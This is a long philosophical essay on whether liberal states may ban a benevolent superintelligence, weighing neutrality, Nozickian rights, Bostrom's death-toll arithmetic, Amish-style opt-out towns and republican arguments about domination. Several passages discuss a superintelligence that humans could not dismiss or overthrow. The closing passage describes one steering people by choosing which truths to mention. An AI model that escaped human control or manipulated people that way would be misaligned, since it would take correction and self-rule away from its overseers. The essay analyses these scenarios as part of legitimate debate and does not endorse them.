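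Patten's test, equal accommodation, seems to favour permission, which gives everyone the same right to use the machine or leave it alone. Under permission, Ben is like the cricketers in Patten's example, who may use the public field but are too few for a game. But the comparison makes permission look better than it is. The cricketers lost nothing when the field opened, because they had no game before, whereas Ben already has the society he wants and could lose it.

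### Why permission also takes sides

Ben can use this to argue that liberals who vote to permit superintelligence also impose something on others. Every political society surrounds its members with options and pressures, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an ethical environment. A government that declines to shape this environment still accepts the one that results, because it could have acted differently. A parliament that permits superintelligence knows that within a generation machines will make the discoveries and guide most of the decisions, so it chooses that world for Ben as surely as it would have chosen the present one for Anna by passing a ban.

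Ronald Dworkin answered that it matters how an environment comes about. In a passage the encyclopedia quotes, he accepts that nobody escapes the influence of other people's ideas about how to live, but wants the environment to arise "organically by the decisions of millions of people" and not from majorities imposing their choices. That describes quite well how horses disappeared from cities, but it fits superintelligence less well, because a handful of executives would decide whether it existed. Millions of people would then decide whether to use it, but by that time the environment would already have changed. Dworkin's principle gives Ben a reason to complain about being left out of the executives' decision, but it does not let him make that decision for everyone by majority vote.

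Most neutralists reply that Ben has shown only that permission has unequal effects, which they already concede is true of every policy. Allowing the printing press put scribes out of work, and legalising contraception made large families less common, but governments could do both without holding that scribes or large families were bad. On their view, only the justification for a policy has to be neutral, so a parliament that permits superintelligence because it has no neutral ground for a ban has treated Ben properly, whatever happens to his way of life.

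### When the change is total and permanent

This answer is convincing for the printing press partly because people who loved manuscripts could still copy them and, with enough others, keep the craft alive. They could also try to persuade people that printed books were vulgar. Their way of life shrank, but its value was still open to debate, and a later generation could revive it. Liberals can tolerate unequal effects more easily when people have these chances.

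Superintelligence might remove them. A few enthusiasts can keep calligraphy going, but a society in which humans make the important discoveries depends on what everyone else does. To the extent that the change is total in this sense, Ben does not have the manuscript lover's consolation.

Permanence is less certain, because a benevolent machine need not be permanent. If the machine would shut down whenever voters asked it to, permission would leave the next generation free to vote for Ben's society. They could not get everything back, because the machine's discoveries would remain and people would still know how to build another. But they would regain their role in discovering whatever was left. If people could not dismiss the machine, or could no longer imagine managing without it, the first generation would have decided for all later ones.

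A ban would certainly be irreversible for many of the people living under it, even if Parliament later repealed it. The option of repeal makes a ban look more cautious than permission, which may be irreversible for a society, but repeal after thirty years would not give Anna those years without pain or bring back anyone who had died in the meantime.

The neutralists' answer therefore still holds in part. However large the effects on Ben, they do not make "a human society is nobler" a reason that Anna could accept. But Ben now seems to be owed more than a neutral justification. If a policy would permanently end his way of life, Patten's concern for fair opportunity requires the state to reduce the harm to him where it can, for example by phasing the machine in slowly, reserving some offices for humans and making sure that voters can switch it off. The same concern does not support a ban, because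 Anna has an equal claim to a fair opportunity and more to lose.

Even if the reply that permission is not neutral succeeds, it shows only that neither policy is more neutral than the other, so Ben still needs a reason to prefer the ban. The obvious reason is that his society is better than Anna's, but neutralists exclude that reason. He might instead propose a vote as a fair way to settle the tie. Quong rejects this for perfectionist laws because he thinks a fair procedure cannot make up for a justification that some reasonable citizens cannot accept, and that a state that acted as if it could would be majoritarian rather than liberal.

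### Susskind on the end of work

The economist Daniel Susskind thinks that AI will make neutrality impossible even in justification. In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), he points out that Rawls and the libertarian Robert Nozick both assumed a labour market with enough variety for people to choose among jobs, so the state could let each worker decide how much pay to give up for more meaningful work. If machines take most of the jobs, that choice disappears. Susskind argues that the government would then favour work over other sources of meaning if it created new jobs, and favour family, community and politics over work if it did not.

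Susskind illustrates this with two policies. A universal basic income pays everyone and leaves them to find meaning where they can, while a job guarantee pays people for work that the state provides. The two distribute money in similar ways, but Susskind thinks that to make a full case for either one, officials must decide whether people need work to live meaningfully. This would be new, because present pension systems encourage leisure in old age probably only as a by-product of technical decisions about retirement incomes. Those systems violate only what he calls strong neutrality, or neutrality of effect. The choice between an income and a job would also violate weak neutrality, or neutrality of justification. Ripstein (2016), in *Liberal Justification and the Limits of Neutrality*, similarly argues that liberalism cannot be neutral about the role of goods such as work, play and community.

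The charge of omission is weaker than it looks. A government that creates no jobs may leave people with nothing but family and community, but it has not judged these to be better than work, so it fails only neutrality of effect. The charge of commission is more serious, but a government could often avoid it by letting people choose. Anna could take her share as an income and Ben could take his as a salary for teaching. Susskind's own evidence supports this. Only 25 per cent of adults surveyed in seventeen advanced economies mentioned their occupation when asked what gave their lives meaning. People evidently differ, and officials can respond to the difference without saying who is right.

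This solution has limits. A salary would not make anyone need Ben's work, and children are a harder case. A school cannot prepare a six-year-old equally for a life of employment and a life without it, so whoever writes the timetable will have to form some opinion about which is worth preparing for. Here Susskind seems right, but needing a view of meaning to write a timetable does not entitle a government to imprison engineers. A ban would not avoid the question either, because it would decide in advance in favour of work.

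### Arneson's autopsy and the disagreement about justice

Richard Arneson thinks neutrality was a mistake from the beginning. His essay *Liberal Neutrality on the Good: An Autopsy* (2003) presents it as an attempt to extend religious toleration to every question about how to live. His deeper objection concerns justice. In *Description of Research*, he writes that he has always resisted theories on which a society could be just whether or not its members "are leading genuinely good lives". If he is right, a government that refuses to ask which lives are good cannot tell whether it is treating people justly. Mang counts him among those who think a state can promote a moral doctrine without disrespecting anyone, provided the doctrine is sound.

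For Arneson, nobody can dismiss Ben's reason for the ban merely because Anna disputes it. Parliament has to ask whether Ben is right. His reason doesn't settle the matter, though, because a state that cares how well lives go must also count Anna's pain, and everyone else's, in full. Anna might do better with Arneson's parliament than with a neutral one that accepted some technical ground for a ban.

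Other critics argue that neutrality is inconsistent, because Rawls's burdens of judgment apply to justice as much as to the good life. People argue as fiercely and as intelligently about abortion and taxation as about the value of work, yet liberals let the state enforce a contested view of justice but not a view of the good. If reasonable disagreement rules out Ben's ban, it seems to rule out the welfare state too.

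Quong answers, as Fowler and Stemplowska explain, that disagreements about justice differ in kind from disagreements about the good life. He imagines Tony and Sara arguing about whether the state may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. Tony stresses religious freedom and Sara equal opportunity, but each recognises the other's value, so whoever loses can see the result as a reasonable reading of principles they share. Quong calls this disagreement justificatory. When Sara argues about recreational drugs with Mike, who relies on the word of God, they share no premise that could settle the matter, so Quong calls their disagreement foundational. He holds that reasonable disagreements about justice are always justificatory and that disagreements about the good life are almost always foundational, or at least could be.

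Fowler and Stemplowska doubt that the line between foundational disputes and others falls where he needs it. If people must share every value that comes up in a dispute for it not to be foundational, then many ordinary disputes about justice are foundational. If they need only share a few basic values, such as freedom and equality, then people who share those could also agree to settle questions about the good by a vote. Fowler and Stemplowska add that many moral positions are entirely rankings of values. Both sides of the abortion debate may value a woman's control of her body and the life of the foetus, but neither side could accept the other's weighting without giving up its own position.

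Anna and Ben fit this description closely. They both value health and human discovery, and differ only over how to rank them. If Tony is allowed to outvote Sara when they rank shared values differently, it is hard to see why Ben should not be allowed to outvote Anna. Quong would answer that human discovery, unlike religious freedom, is not a political value, meaning one that belongs to the shared idea of fair cooperation between equals. That is true, but it restates the distinction between justice and the good without explaining it.

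Another defence of neutrality is that a society must have common rules about justice but can let each person decide how to live. Fowler and Stemplowska reply that justice does not always need a common rule, since a state could leave schooling or health care to private choice. Superintelligence poses the converse problem for this defence, because it raises a question about how to live that people cannot each settle for themselves. If Anna is free to pursue a life with superintelligence, Ben's surroundings are transformed too, and the life Ben wants requires a law that stops her.

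The objection from equally deep disagreement therefore substantially weakens neutrality as an absolute prohibition, but it does much less to support the ban. Joseph Chan, a moderate perfectionist whom Fowler and Stemplowska discuss, compares John, who is wise and musical and has good friends, with Mark, who spends his days chasing drugs. Chan thinks no reasonable person would deny that John has the better life, and he would let the state act on such judgments. But Anna wants healthy hands and long afternoons with her sister, a life that many thoughtful people would choose. Reasonable people can therefore dispute Ben's judgment, so a state that may act only on undisputed judgments may not act on his.

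### Constitutional essentials or ordinary law

Rawls applied his requirement only to "constitutional essentials" and matters of basic justice. The essentials are the structure of government and citizens' basic rights and liberties, and basic justice covers the distribution of important resources such as income and wealth. On other questions, citizens and legislators may vote according to their whole view of life. If a ban on superintelligence is ordinary legislation, Ben may vote for it out of love for human discovery without violating Rawls's requirement.

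A ban on superintelligence is arguably ordinary legislation. No constitution includes a right to a superintelligence, and parliaments routinely ban dangerous dogs and certain pesticides without appealing to a theory of legitimacy. The builders would lose one line of business but keep their freedom of speech and their right to vote.

The opposing case is stronger. A machine that could cure most diseases would be among the most important resources a society had ever had to distribute, and withholding it from everyone is also a decision about distribution. It could also change the structure of government if ministers came to depend on it. Some critics, including the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, doubt that anyone can draw Rawls's line at all, because almost everything a government does affects rights or resources indirectly. Superintelligence would affect them directly. Those who, like Quong,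 see no good reason to exempt ordinary laws would apply the requirement to the ban anyway.

But if the ban concerns basic justice because so much depends on the machine, so does the decision to permit it. Anna has to justify her vote for permission with a reason Ben could accept, for example that sick people have a claim to treatment that exists and would harm nobody. She can't rely on the view that ease is better than struggle. Ben has to do the same for the ban. He might say that citizens should make their own laws and be able to dismiss whoever governs them, which Anna could accept however little she cares about physics. If a majority voted for a ban for such reasons, Rawls would regard it as legitimate law and binding on Anna, even if she thought it a mistake. It would no longer be a good-life ban, though, because Ben would be defending self-rule as something citizens owe one another,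 whether or not it makes their lives better.

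## The libertarian objection and the possibility of opting out

Even if Ben defended the ban as a protection for self-rule, libertarians would still object to it. They hold that people own themselves and whatever they have fairly acquired, so an engineer may build a superintelligence and sell its help to Anna as long as neither of them violates anyone's rights. Neutralists could accept the ban if there were a better reason for it, but libertarians judge a law by what it does to people. The engineer would go to prison for the same harmless act whether Parliament passed the ban out of love for human discovery or to protect democracy.

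### Nozick's side constraints

Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do to a person for any goal, however good. For example, a sheriff may not punish a man he knows to be innocent, even to calm a mob that is about to kill five people. Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. Someone who puts up with discomfort at the dentist today benefits by avoiding toothache next month, but when a state sacrifices one citizen for others, the benefit goes to someone else. Nozick left open whether rights give way when respecting them would lead to catastrophe.

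The engineer has a strong claim on this view if she bought her chips, hired willing staff and sells only to willing customers. Nozick thinks a medical researcher who makes a new drug and refuses to sell it except on his own terms wrongs nobody, because other people are no worse off than if the drug had never existed. By the same reasoning, the engineer could keep her machine to herself. Her claim would be weaker if she had trained it on books she copied without permission. She would then owe the authors money, but that is no reason to prohibit the machine.

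Anna, the willing patient, has a right to buy the cure without interference. Nozick held that people may do anything to themselves, or let someone else do it to them, unless they have taken on an obligation to a third party. So Anna may let the machine treat her hands and also run her life. Neighbours who expect her to regret this may only try to talk her out of it.

Ben, the unwilling bystander, has the weakest claim. Nozick imagines a man who must marry the one woman left or stay single, because all the others have chosen someone else. Nozick argues that nobody has forced him, since each of the others had a right to choose. Ben loses his society in much the same way, because other people prefer to ask the machine, and he never had a right to live among people who need physicists.

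Nozick also argued that liberty upsets patterns. Suppose everyone lived in the society Ben wants and could spend their money as they pleased. Some would pay the engineer for answers, and soon the machine would be making the discoveries. Ben could keep his society only by continually stopping trades that both sides wanted.

Yet Nozick would have understood Ben's fear. In the same book he describes an experience machine that could make people believe they were writing a great novel while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things as well as experience doing them. He also imagines a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever results its user would have produced. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines. That is very close to Ben's objection to superintelligence, but nothing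 in Nozick's theory would let the state ban the machines.

The rights Nozick defends are strong enough to defeat the ban, but few people accept rights that strong. He compared taxing wages to forced labour, so anyone who thinks the state may tax Ben to treat Anna's arthritis has rejected his theory. They can still hold a weaker principle, that the state needs a weighty reason to stop people from doing what harms nobody. This principle also counts against the ban, but Ben can answer it by showing that he has enough to lose.

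### Liberty, feasibility and China

Current critics of a ban rarely argue from rights alone. The clearest argument about liberty is Del Schlangen's article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Schlangen objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems for what they could do, before they had harmed anyone. The bill would prohibit developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate AI research, so Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already built. Its criminal penalties would also apply to people who broke the law recklessly without intending to.

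The complaints about recklessness and existing models concern drafting, and Congress could answer them with a narrower bill. The complaint about punishing people who have harmed nobody is an objection to the ban itself. It is less convincing when harm is likely, since most people accept laws against drunk driving. But it applies fully to a ban meant to protect the good life, because a benevolent machine would not injure anyone.

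Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, also appeals to liberty. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Castro (2025) argues that a ban would break with an American tradition of protecting "the freedom to think and innovate". He also makes claims about economic strength and national security, and would accept audits of high-risk systems, which a strict libertarian might not. In its statement on the Sanders–Casar bill, ITIF (2026) emphasised medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. A ban would forgo these benefits, which would matter even to someone who did not believe in a right to build.

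Reason's *AI relies on data centers* (2026) makes a free-market argument against a different proposal, Sanders's moratorium on data centres. It argues that AI companies, unless taxpayers subsidise them, profit only by selling a service that customers value at more than its price. This fits Anna, who would pay a great deal for a cure, but leaves out Ben, who takes no part in the trade and lives with its effects.

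Dean Ball's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, published in *Arena* magazine in March 2025, is mainly about whether American institutions could put powerful AI to use, and less about liberty than its title suggests. For example, Ball doubts that the drug regulator could handle medicines tailored to a single patient, which no ordinary clinical trial can test. He warns that regulation could deprive law-abiding people of many benefits while malicious users ignored it. This is a point about feasibility, though it also bears on fairness. Ball ends by questioning whether people should want machines to "watch over" them. He would rather they used AI as a tool for ambitious projects than built a society around risk management and a universal basic income. This view of the good life is fairly close to Ben's, but Ball wants institutions that encourage it and does not propose to ban the alternative.

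Ball argued against a ban more directly in a debate with Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, recorded in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball said that any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover systems that people would want, such as one that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and reasoned about law better than any lawyer, but threatened nobody. Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence, because companies could instead show independent experts that a product's harms were acceptably small, as drug makers do.

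Tegmark's answer works for a safety law but not for a ban meant to protect the good life, because a benevolent machine would pass the experts' tests. Parliament would instead have to distinguish tools that help people achieve things from machines that achieve things for them. A program that checks a proof helps the mathematician, and one that finds the proof does the work for her, but one that suggests the next step could do either, depending on the mathematician who uses it.

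Ball also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to what the people want once they want it. Ben would reply that the change may be permanent.

Other critics say little about liberty. Townhall's *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) instead recommends regulation and security measures, which both involve state interference. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that investors and armies want the technology too much to stop. It adds that a Western ban would move research to China, North Korea and criminal gangs, so that only outlaws would have superintelligence. ITIF warns that a ban in the United States would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risks. Ball is more sceptical about rivalry with China, and asks in Arena whether an open plan to secure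 lasting American supremacy might itself start a war.

These warnings about rivals are much weaker if the machine is assumed to be benevolent, because a machine that harms nobody would not help rivals attack. But the point about feasibility still holds. If another country built a benevolent superintelligence, its cures and proofs would soon reach Ben's country, and the ban would have burdened his country without preserving human discovery. A good-life ban therefore has to be worldwide to protect everything Ben cares about.

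The Mindplex article opposes the ban, but it also calls creating superintelligent "mind children" humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty". That conception of the good is as contestable as Ben's.

### How much power a ban would need

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the worry about state power in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, another online supplement to their book. They point out that governments already ban chemical weapons and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Restricting one more research programme, they say, would be "a drop in the bucket". This is a reasonable answer if the machine is dangerous. But chemical weapons kill people who have not consented, so even Nozick could support a ban on them, and that ban is no precedent for banning something that harms nobody.

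The answer also depends on how hard the ban is to enforce. Training a leading model currently takes thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can find buildings full of them. In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, the measures against it "would need to become onerous", and would fail sooner, so they also want to restrict research into better algorithms. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists a strong control apparatus and a drift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could go wrong.

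A permanent ban is more likely to face this problem than a delay. As hardware gets cheaper over fifty or a hundred years, enforcing the ban could require the police to monitor private computers and censor scientific papers. Ben would then live under surveillance too, and would have given up some of the self-rule the ban was meant to protect.

### The cost of delay

The rights objection would be just as strong if a ban cost no lives. Most people would care more about the deaths, which one can estimate with a simple calculation:

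deaths from delay = deaths per year × share preventable × years of delay

Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The other two inputs are assumptions. The "preventable" share should include only deaths that a superintelligence could have prevented and that human researchers or weaker AI could not. Slow clinical trials do not change the result much, because they would delay the cures by the same amount with or without the ban. The calculation also assumes that annual deaths stay constant.

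| Assumed share preventable | 1-year delay | 10-year delay | 40-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 62 million | 250 million |
| 50% | 31 million | 310 million | 1.2 billion |
| 90% | 56 million | 560 million | 2.2 billion |

If people eventually find the same cures themselves, even a permanent ban on superintelligence only delays those cures. Ben said he would wait forty years for a human cure. If a superintelligence could have prevented half of all deaths during that time, about 1.2 billion people would die who could have been saved. If it could have prevented only one in ten, the number would still be about 240 million, roughly three times the population of Germany.

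These figures are so large because the machine is assumed to be benevolent. Suppose instead that it might kill all 8.3 billion people alive, and that ten years of research would remove the risk. At a risk of 5 per cent, launching now would cause about 415 million deaths on average, more than the 310 million in the middle of the table. Launching now and waiting ten years would cause the same number of deaths on average if the risk were a little under 4 per cent. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore want the machine soon if they think the risk is 1 per cent, but be willing to wait if they think it is 10 per cent.

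### Counting years of life instead of deaths

Bostrom reaches a much bolder conclusion by counting years of life. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is greater than 40, so the risk of universal death must be below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

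When he assumes that research reduces the risk over time, the best delay in most of his models is only a few years. Never launching is best in these models if the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it. If the machine is benevolent, there is no risk to reduce, so a delay would not improve safety.

His model also allows for the quality of life, so we can use it to work out how bad life with superintelligence would have to be for a ban to give people more good life overall. If the machine were completely safe, a ban would do so only if each year with the machine was worth less than 40/1,400 of a year now, or about ten days, which hardly anyone could believe. But if the machine added only 20 years, life with it would only have to be less than two-thirds as good as life now, and some defenders of the ban might well believe it would be.

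A defender could also deny that the value of a life grows with every extra year. Bostrom considers the view that a life, like a cup, is full at about seventy. He thinks this view appeals to people mainly because old age now brings pain and loneliness, which the machine would cure. Even if the view is right, it gives no reason to accept deaths at forty.

The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers against fixating on its specific numbers, because it leaves out factors such as the interests of future generations. Bostrom did consider people who might live in the far future in his earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*. He found there too that delay would lose enormous value, but concluded that utilitarians should maximise safety rather than speed, since extinction would lose the whole future and delay only a little of it.

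If superintelligence is dangerous, the argument from lives saved can favor a launch that the argument from rights opposes. A surgeon operates on one patient, who has agreed to the risk, but a launch would put everyone at risk, whether or not they had agreed. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Nozick refused to accept the kind of reasoning that would justify gambling with Ben's life for Anna's sake because the average person benefits.

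Nozick did not think people could forbid every risk, since nobody could then drive a car. He would let them prohibit seriously dangerous activities, but they would sometimes have to compensate those who lost by it. People who forbid an epileptic to drive, for example, might have to pay for his taxis. That duty applies when a prohibition puts someone at a disadvantage compared with others. A ban on superintelligence would deny it to everyone, so it is unclear whether Anna would be owed anything, and no payment would make up for the loss of a cure. But a libertarian who accepts this reasoning can support banning a dangerous superintelligence while opposing a ban on a benevolent one.

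### Communities with and without the machine

If the machine is benevolent, Anna and Ben might not need a common rule. Nozick ends his book with a "framework for utopia", in which people can found any community they like, join any that will accept them and leave when they want to. The communities need not be libertarian. One could forbid private property and another could require daily prayer, as long as the members had chosen to live there. Ben and others like him could found a town where nobody may use a superintelligence, and Anna could live somewhere else.

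Nozick distinguished three kinds of utopian. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into one kind of community, missionary utopians would try to persuade everyone to join it, and existential utopians only want it to exist for those who choose it. Someone who supports a good-life ban is an imperialistic utopian in this sense. Ben could get much of what he wants as an existential utopian, if a town like his could survive.

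Mill gave another reason for letting both kinds of community exist: he wanted "experiments of living", because people are fallible and learn which ways of life are worthwhile by seeing others try them. The first premise of the case for a ban, that a benevolent superintelligence would erode striving, achievement and self-rule, is largely a forecast. Comparing neighbouring towns that had made different choices would show within a generation or two whether it was true, but a ban would prevent anyone from finding out.

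Mill applied the idea to a hard case, the Mormons of Utah. He disapproved strongly of polygamy but opposed suppressing it by force. The Mormons had moved to a remote place to live by their own rules, and he thought others should leave them alone if they attacked nobody and allowed dissatisfied members "perfect freedom of departure".

### What the Amish show

The Amish have refused parts of modern technology for over a century, and there are now around 400,000 of them in North America. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, decides which devices its members may use by considering how each would affect the community. Most districts forbid owning a car, because people who can easily drive away see less of their neighbours. Many forbid a telephone in the house but allow a shared one in a hut at the end of the lane.

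The Amish have preserved the good of being needed by one's neighbours, which no individual can preserve alone. Most refuse commercial insurance, so a family whose barn burns down relies on other members to rebuild it. Everyone knows that a contractor with a crane could do the work, but because the community as a whole has given up insurance, the family really does need its neighbours. A collective refusal can therefore protect people's usefulness to one another even when the surrounding society doesn't need their work.

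However, the Amish still depend on the modern state. They are pacifists, so they rely on other people's police and soldiers. Ben's town would depend on the outside world even more. A benevolent machine would not attack the town, but it would probably have to stop the epidemics and asteroids that threatened everyone. The townspeople could run their own council and schools, but they would know that their survival depended on a machine they refused to use.

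Ben's town would also face economic pressure. As land became more expensive, many Amish men left farming for carpentry and small workshops, whose customers are mostly outsiders. If machines made nearly everything cheaply, outsiders might still buy a handmade chair for its history, but the town would have little else to sell, and it would still need outside money for land and taxes. In 1965, Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security taxes because of their religious objection to insurance. A state that permitted superintelligence could similarly give the town land and exempt it from tax. That would be a cheap way to give Ben the fair opportunity that Patten thinks the state owes him.

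Children did not choose the town, and Nozick thought they posed difficult problems, because a community may not want them to hear about the alternatives they need to know about. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court should have asked the children what they wanted. Young Amish people choose whether to be baptized, usually around the age of twenty, and more than four in five stay. But those who leave have had less schooling than other Americans, and the church shuns anyone who leaves after baptism.

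A benevolent superintelligence would make leaving Ben's town easier in one way, because it could teach people who left whatever the town's schools hadn't. Medical care is a more serious problem. Courts in many countries order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds. They would surely order treatment for a girl in Ben's town who had leukaemia, since she might otherwise die before she was old enough to choose. The town could therefore refuse the machine's help for its adults but probably not for its children.

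Even adults would find it hard to refuse help they knew was available. Many Amish and Mennonite children in Pennsylvania are born with rare inherited diseases. In 1989 a paediatrician, Holmes Morton, founded the Clinic for Special Children in Lancaster County to treat them. Amish and Mennonite neighbours put up the timber frame of its building, and they still raise money for it at auctions. People who manage without cars and mains electricity were glad to have modern genetics for their children. Ben's neighbours would probably make similar exceptions, perhaps for cancer first and then for arthritis.

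The Amish have made such exceptions without becoming like everyone else, so the exceptions need not destroy the community, though they do show the limits of what a town can preserve. Its members could raise one another's barns, teach their own children and govern themselves by vote, but Ben's best pupils would know that they could not be the first to discover a cure if the machine in the next valley already had it.

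### Whether a global ban leaves any exit

So if superintelligence is permitted, Ben can partly opt out. How far Anna can opt out of a ban depends on how widely it applies. If only her own country had one, she could move abroad or travel for treatment, as patients already do for operations that their own governments forbid. That would be expensive, and harder for someone in constant pain, but possible.

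Many supporters of a ban want a worldwide one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while leaving people the safe applications they already have. Anna could keep whatever help she gets from today's AI, but no country could offer her more. She could still campaign for repeal, but she might die before it happened.

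Scher and colleagues have a good reason to let nobody opt out, because they are trying to prevent human extinction. A machine that might kill everyone endangers the people who stay at home as much as those who move abroad to use it. A ban for the sake of the good life cannot rely on that reason, because if the machine is benevolent, letting Anna leave endangers nobody.

Suppose the nations that adopted a good-life ban let one island keep a benevolent superintelligence. Anna could move there and get her cure. Ben would object that the island's discoveries would soon reach the rest of the world, so human scientists would have nothing left to find. The nations could answer him by forbidding the islanders to send discoveries out. That would be harsh, since a mother on the mainland would have to emigrate to save her child, but much less harsh than having no island. If Ben opposed even a sealed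 island, he would be asking to control people who had left his society and sent nothing back. His remaining complaint would be that he knew the answers existed somewhere, which is a very weak reason to keep Anna from her cure.

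## Arguments for a ban that claim to be neutral

Ben could argue for a ban without claiming that his society is nobler than Anna's. He could say that a superintelligence would have a master's power over everyone, however kindly it behaved, or that it would weaken abilities that every citizen needs. He could also say that people who did not know their own prospects would insure themselves against it, or that many people would use it only because everyone else did, and would rather it did not exist. Anna could accept reasons like these without caring who cures her arthritis, so the objection from neutrality might not apply to them.

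### Living under a kind master

The argument about masters comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) follows the account of domination given by the philosopher Philip Pettit, republicanism's leading modern defender, in which the stronger party can interfere "with impunity and at will". Republicans say that a slave whose master never gives him an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. He would count as free if liberty meant only that nobody interferes. The slave knows that his master has this power, so he flatters the master and guesses at his wishes, and the master controls him without doing anything.

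Interference can also occur without domination. An alcoholic who asks a friend to lock the drinks cupboard loses an option, but the friend is following his instructions. Republicans think laws can also interfere without dominating if citizens can challenge them and dismiss the people who make them.

Hamilton applies this account to the algorithms behind advertising and social media. A man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser so that advertisements on a shared screen do not spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour to suit a system he cannot control, even though nobody has interfered with him. Hamilton doubts that people can escape by opting out, because they would have to give up most of the internet and would still live under governments elected by people the algorithms had influenced. He wants users to have more control over algorithms, and he wants international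 institutions that can hold the companies to account. His argument therefore supports regulation, and he does not want to prevent the development of AI.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, goes much further and argues that people would be unfree under a superintelligence even if it never harmed them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that people might be lucky enough to become the machines' pets. Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". In his view, a government is compatible with freedom only if it gives citizens reasons they accept and they can stop it when they are not convinced, if necessary by overthrowing it. He argues that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", which free citizens pass because they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People could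 not do that with a machine whose goodwill they depended on. Sparrow concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, people have strong reason to halt it.

In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) borrows a similar argument from an old opponent, the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Agar's 2010 book against radical human enhancement attacked four writers, including Hughes, who is a transhumanist. Agar feared that greatly enhanced people would threaten everyone else's autonomy even if they meant well. As Hughes puts it, "benevolence from an incomprehensible power still falls under that power's rule". Hughes still thinks Agar was wrong about enhanced people, since a woman with a brain implant for dementia is still somebody's daughter, votes and pays taxes. But he thinks the argument is right about superintelligent machines, because they would arrive all at once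 and could have minds unlike any that evolution has produced.

Hughes proposes a conservative "immigration policy" for machines rather than a permanent ban. A democratic state would decide whether and how AI with a will of its own may emerge, and would expand that AI's legal status only as it earned people's trust. Hughes would admit only beings prepared to live with humans in rough equality. A superintelligence might have trouble meeting that condition, since any equality would last only as long as the superintelligence chose to hold back.

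### Whether people should want to be completely free

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument implies that even believers should hope God does not exist. God, as many philosophers conceive him, could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him. Luck thinks the mistake is to want as much freedom as possible. He imagines that people, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. A friendly superintelligence that could never act against their interests would let them, whereas one that could overrule them would stop the slaughter. Luck thinks the second future is better, so people should want to be only "optimally free", under a power that interferes only when that is right. He compares this to parents, who need some power over their children to care for them.

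The example shows that other things can matter more than freedom from domination. It does not show that people under such a machine would be free, and Luck accepts that they would not be. The comparison with parents is weak, as he partly concedes, because adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. The comparison with God also leaves out the fact that people can decide whether to build a master for themselves, whereas nobody decides whether God exists.

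Still, Luck's main point counts against a ban. If the lives of aliens can outweigh freedom from domination, the lives of people with cancer presumably can too. Sparrow himself allows that people might in some circumstances be right to become a machine's pets, though he says the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed". A cure for most diseases might well meet that standard.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, object instead that an algorithm has no will of its own and so cannot dominate anyone. They also argue that rule by algorithm could free citizens from officials' moods and prejudices. Their argument is plausible for a program that works out parking fines from published rules, but less so for a superintelligence that forms plans and chooses between aims. Sparks and Jayaram also want citizens to be able to contest the algorithm's decisions, which Sparrow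 thinks people could not do.

### Constitutional limits, consent and an off switch

Parliament could write a constitution that forbade a superintelligence to act without authorisation, but such limits work only if somebody can enforce them. Central bankers know more about money than most legislators, but they do not dominate the country, partly because legislators can change the bank's mandate and occasionally do. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would be different. If the domination comes from the gap in ability rather than from a badly designed institution, reforming the institution will not remove it.

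This argument infers power from intelligence too quickly. A superintelligence that could only answer questions, on computers that people guarded, would have much less power than one that ran the electricity grid and commanded the police. It would still have some power, because even if it never lied, it could choose which truths to mention, and people who could not follow its reasoning might not notice which conclusions it was leading them to.

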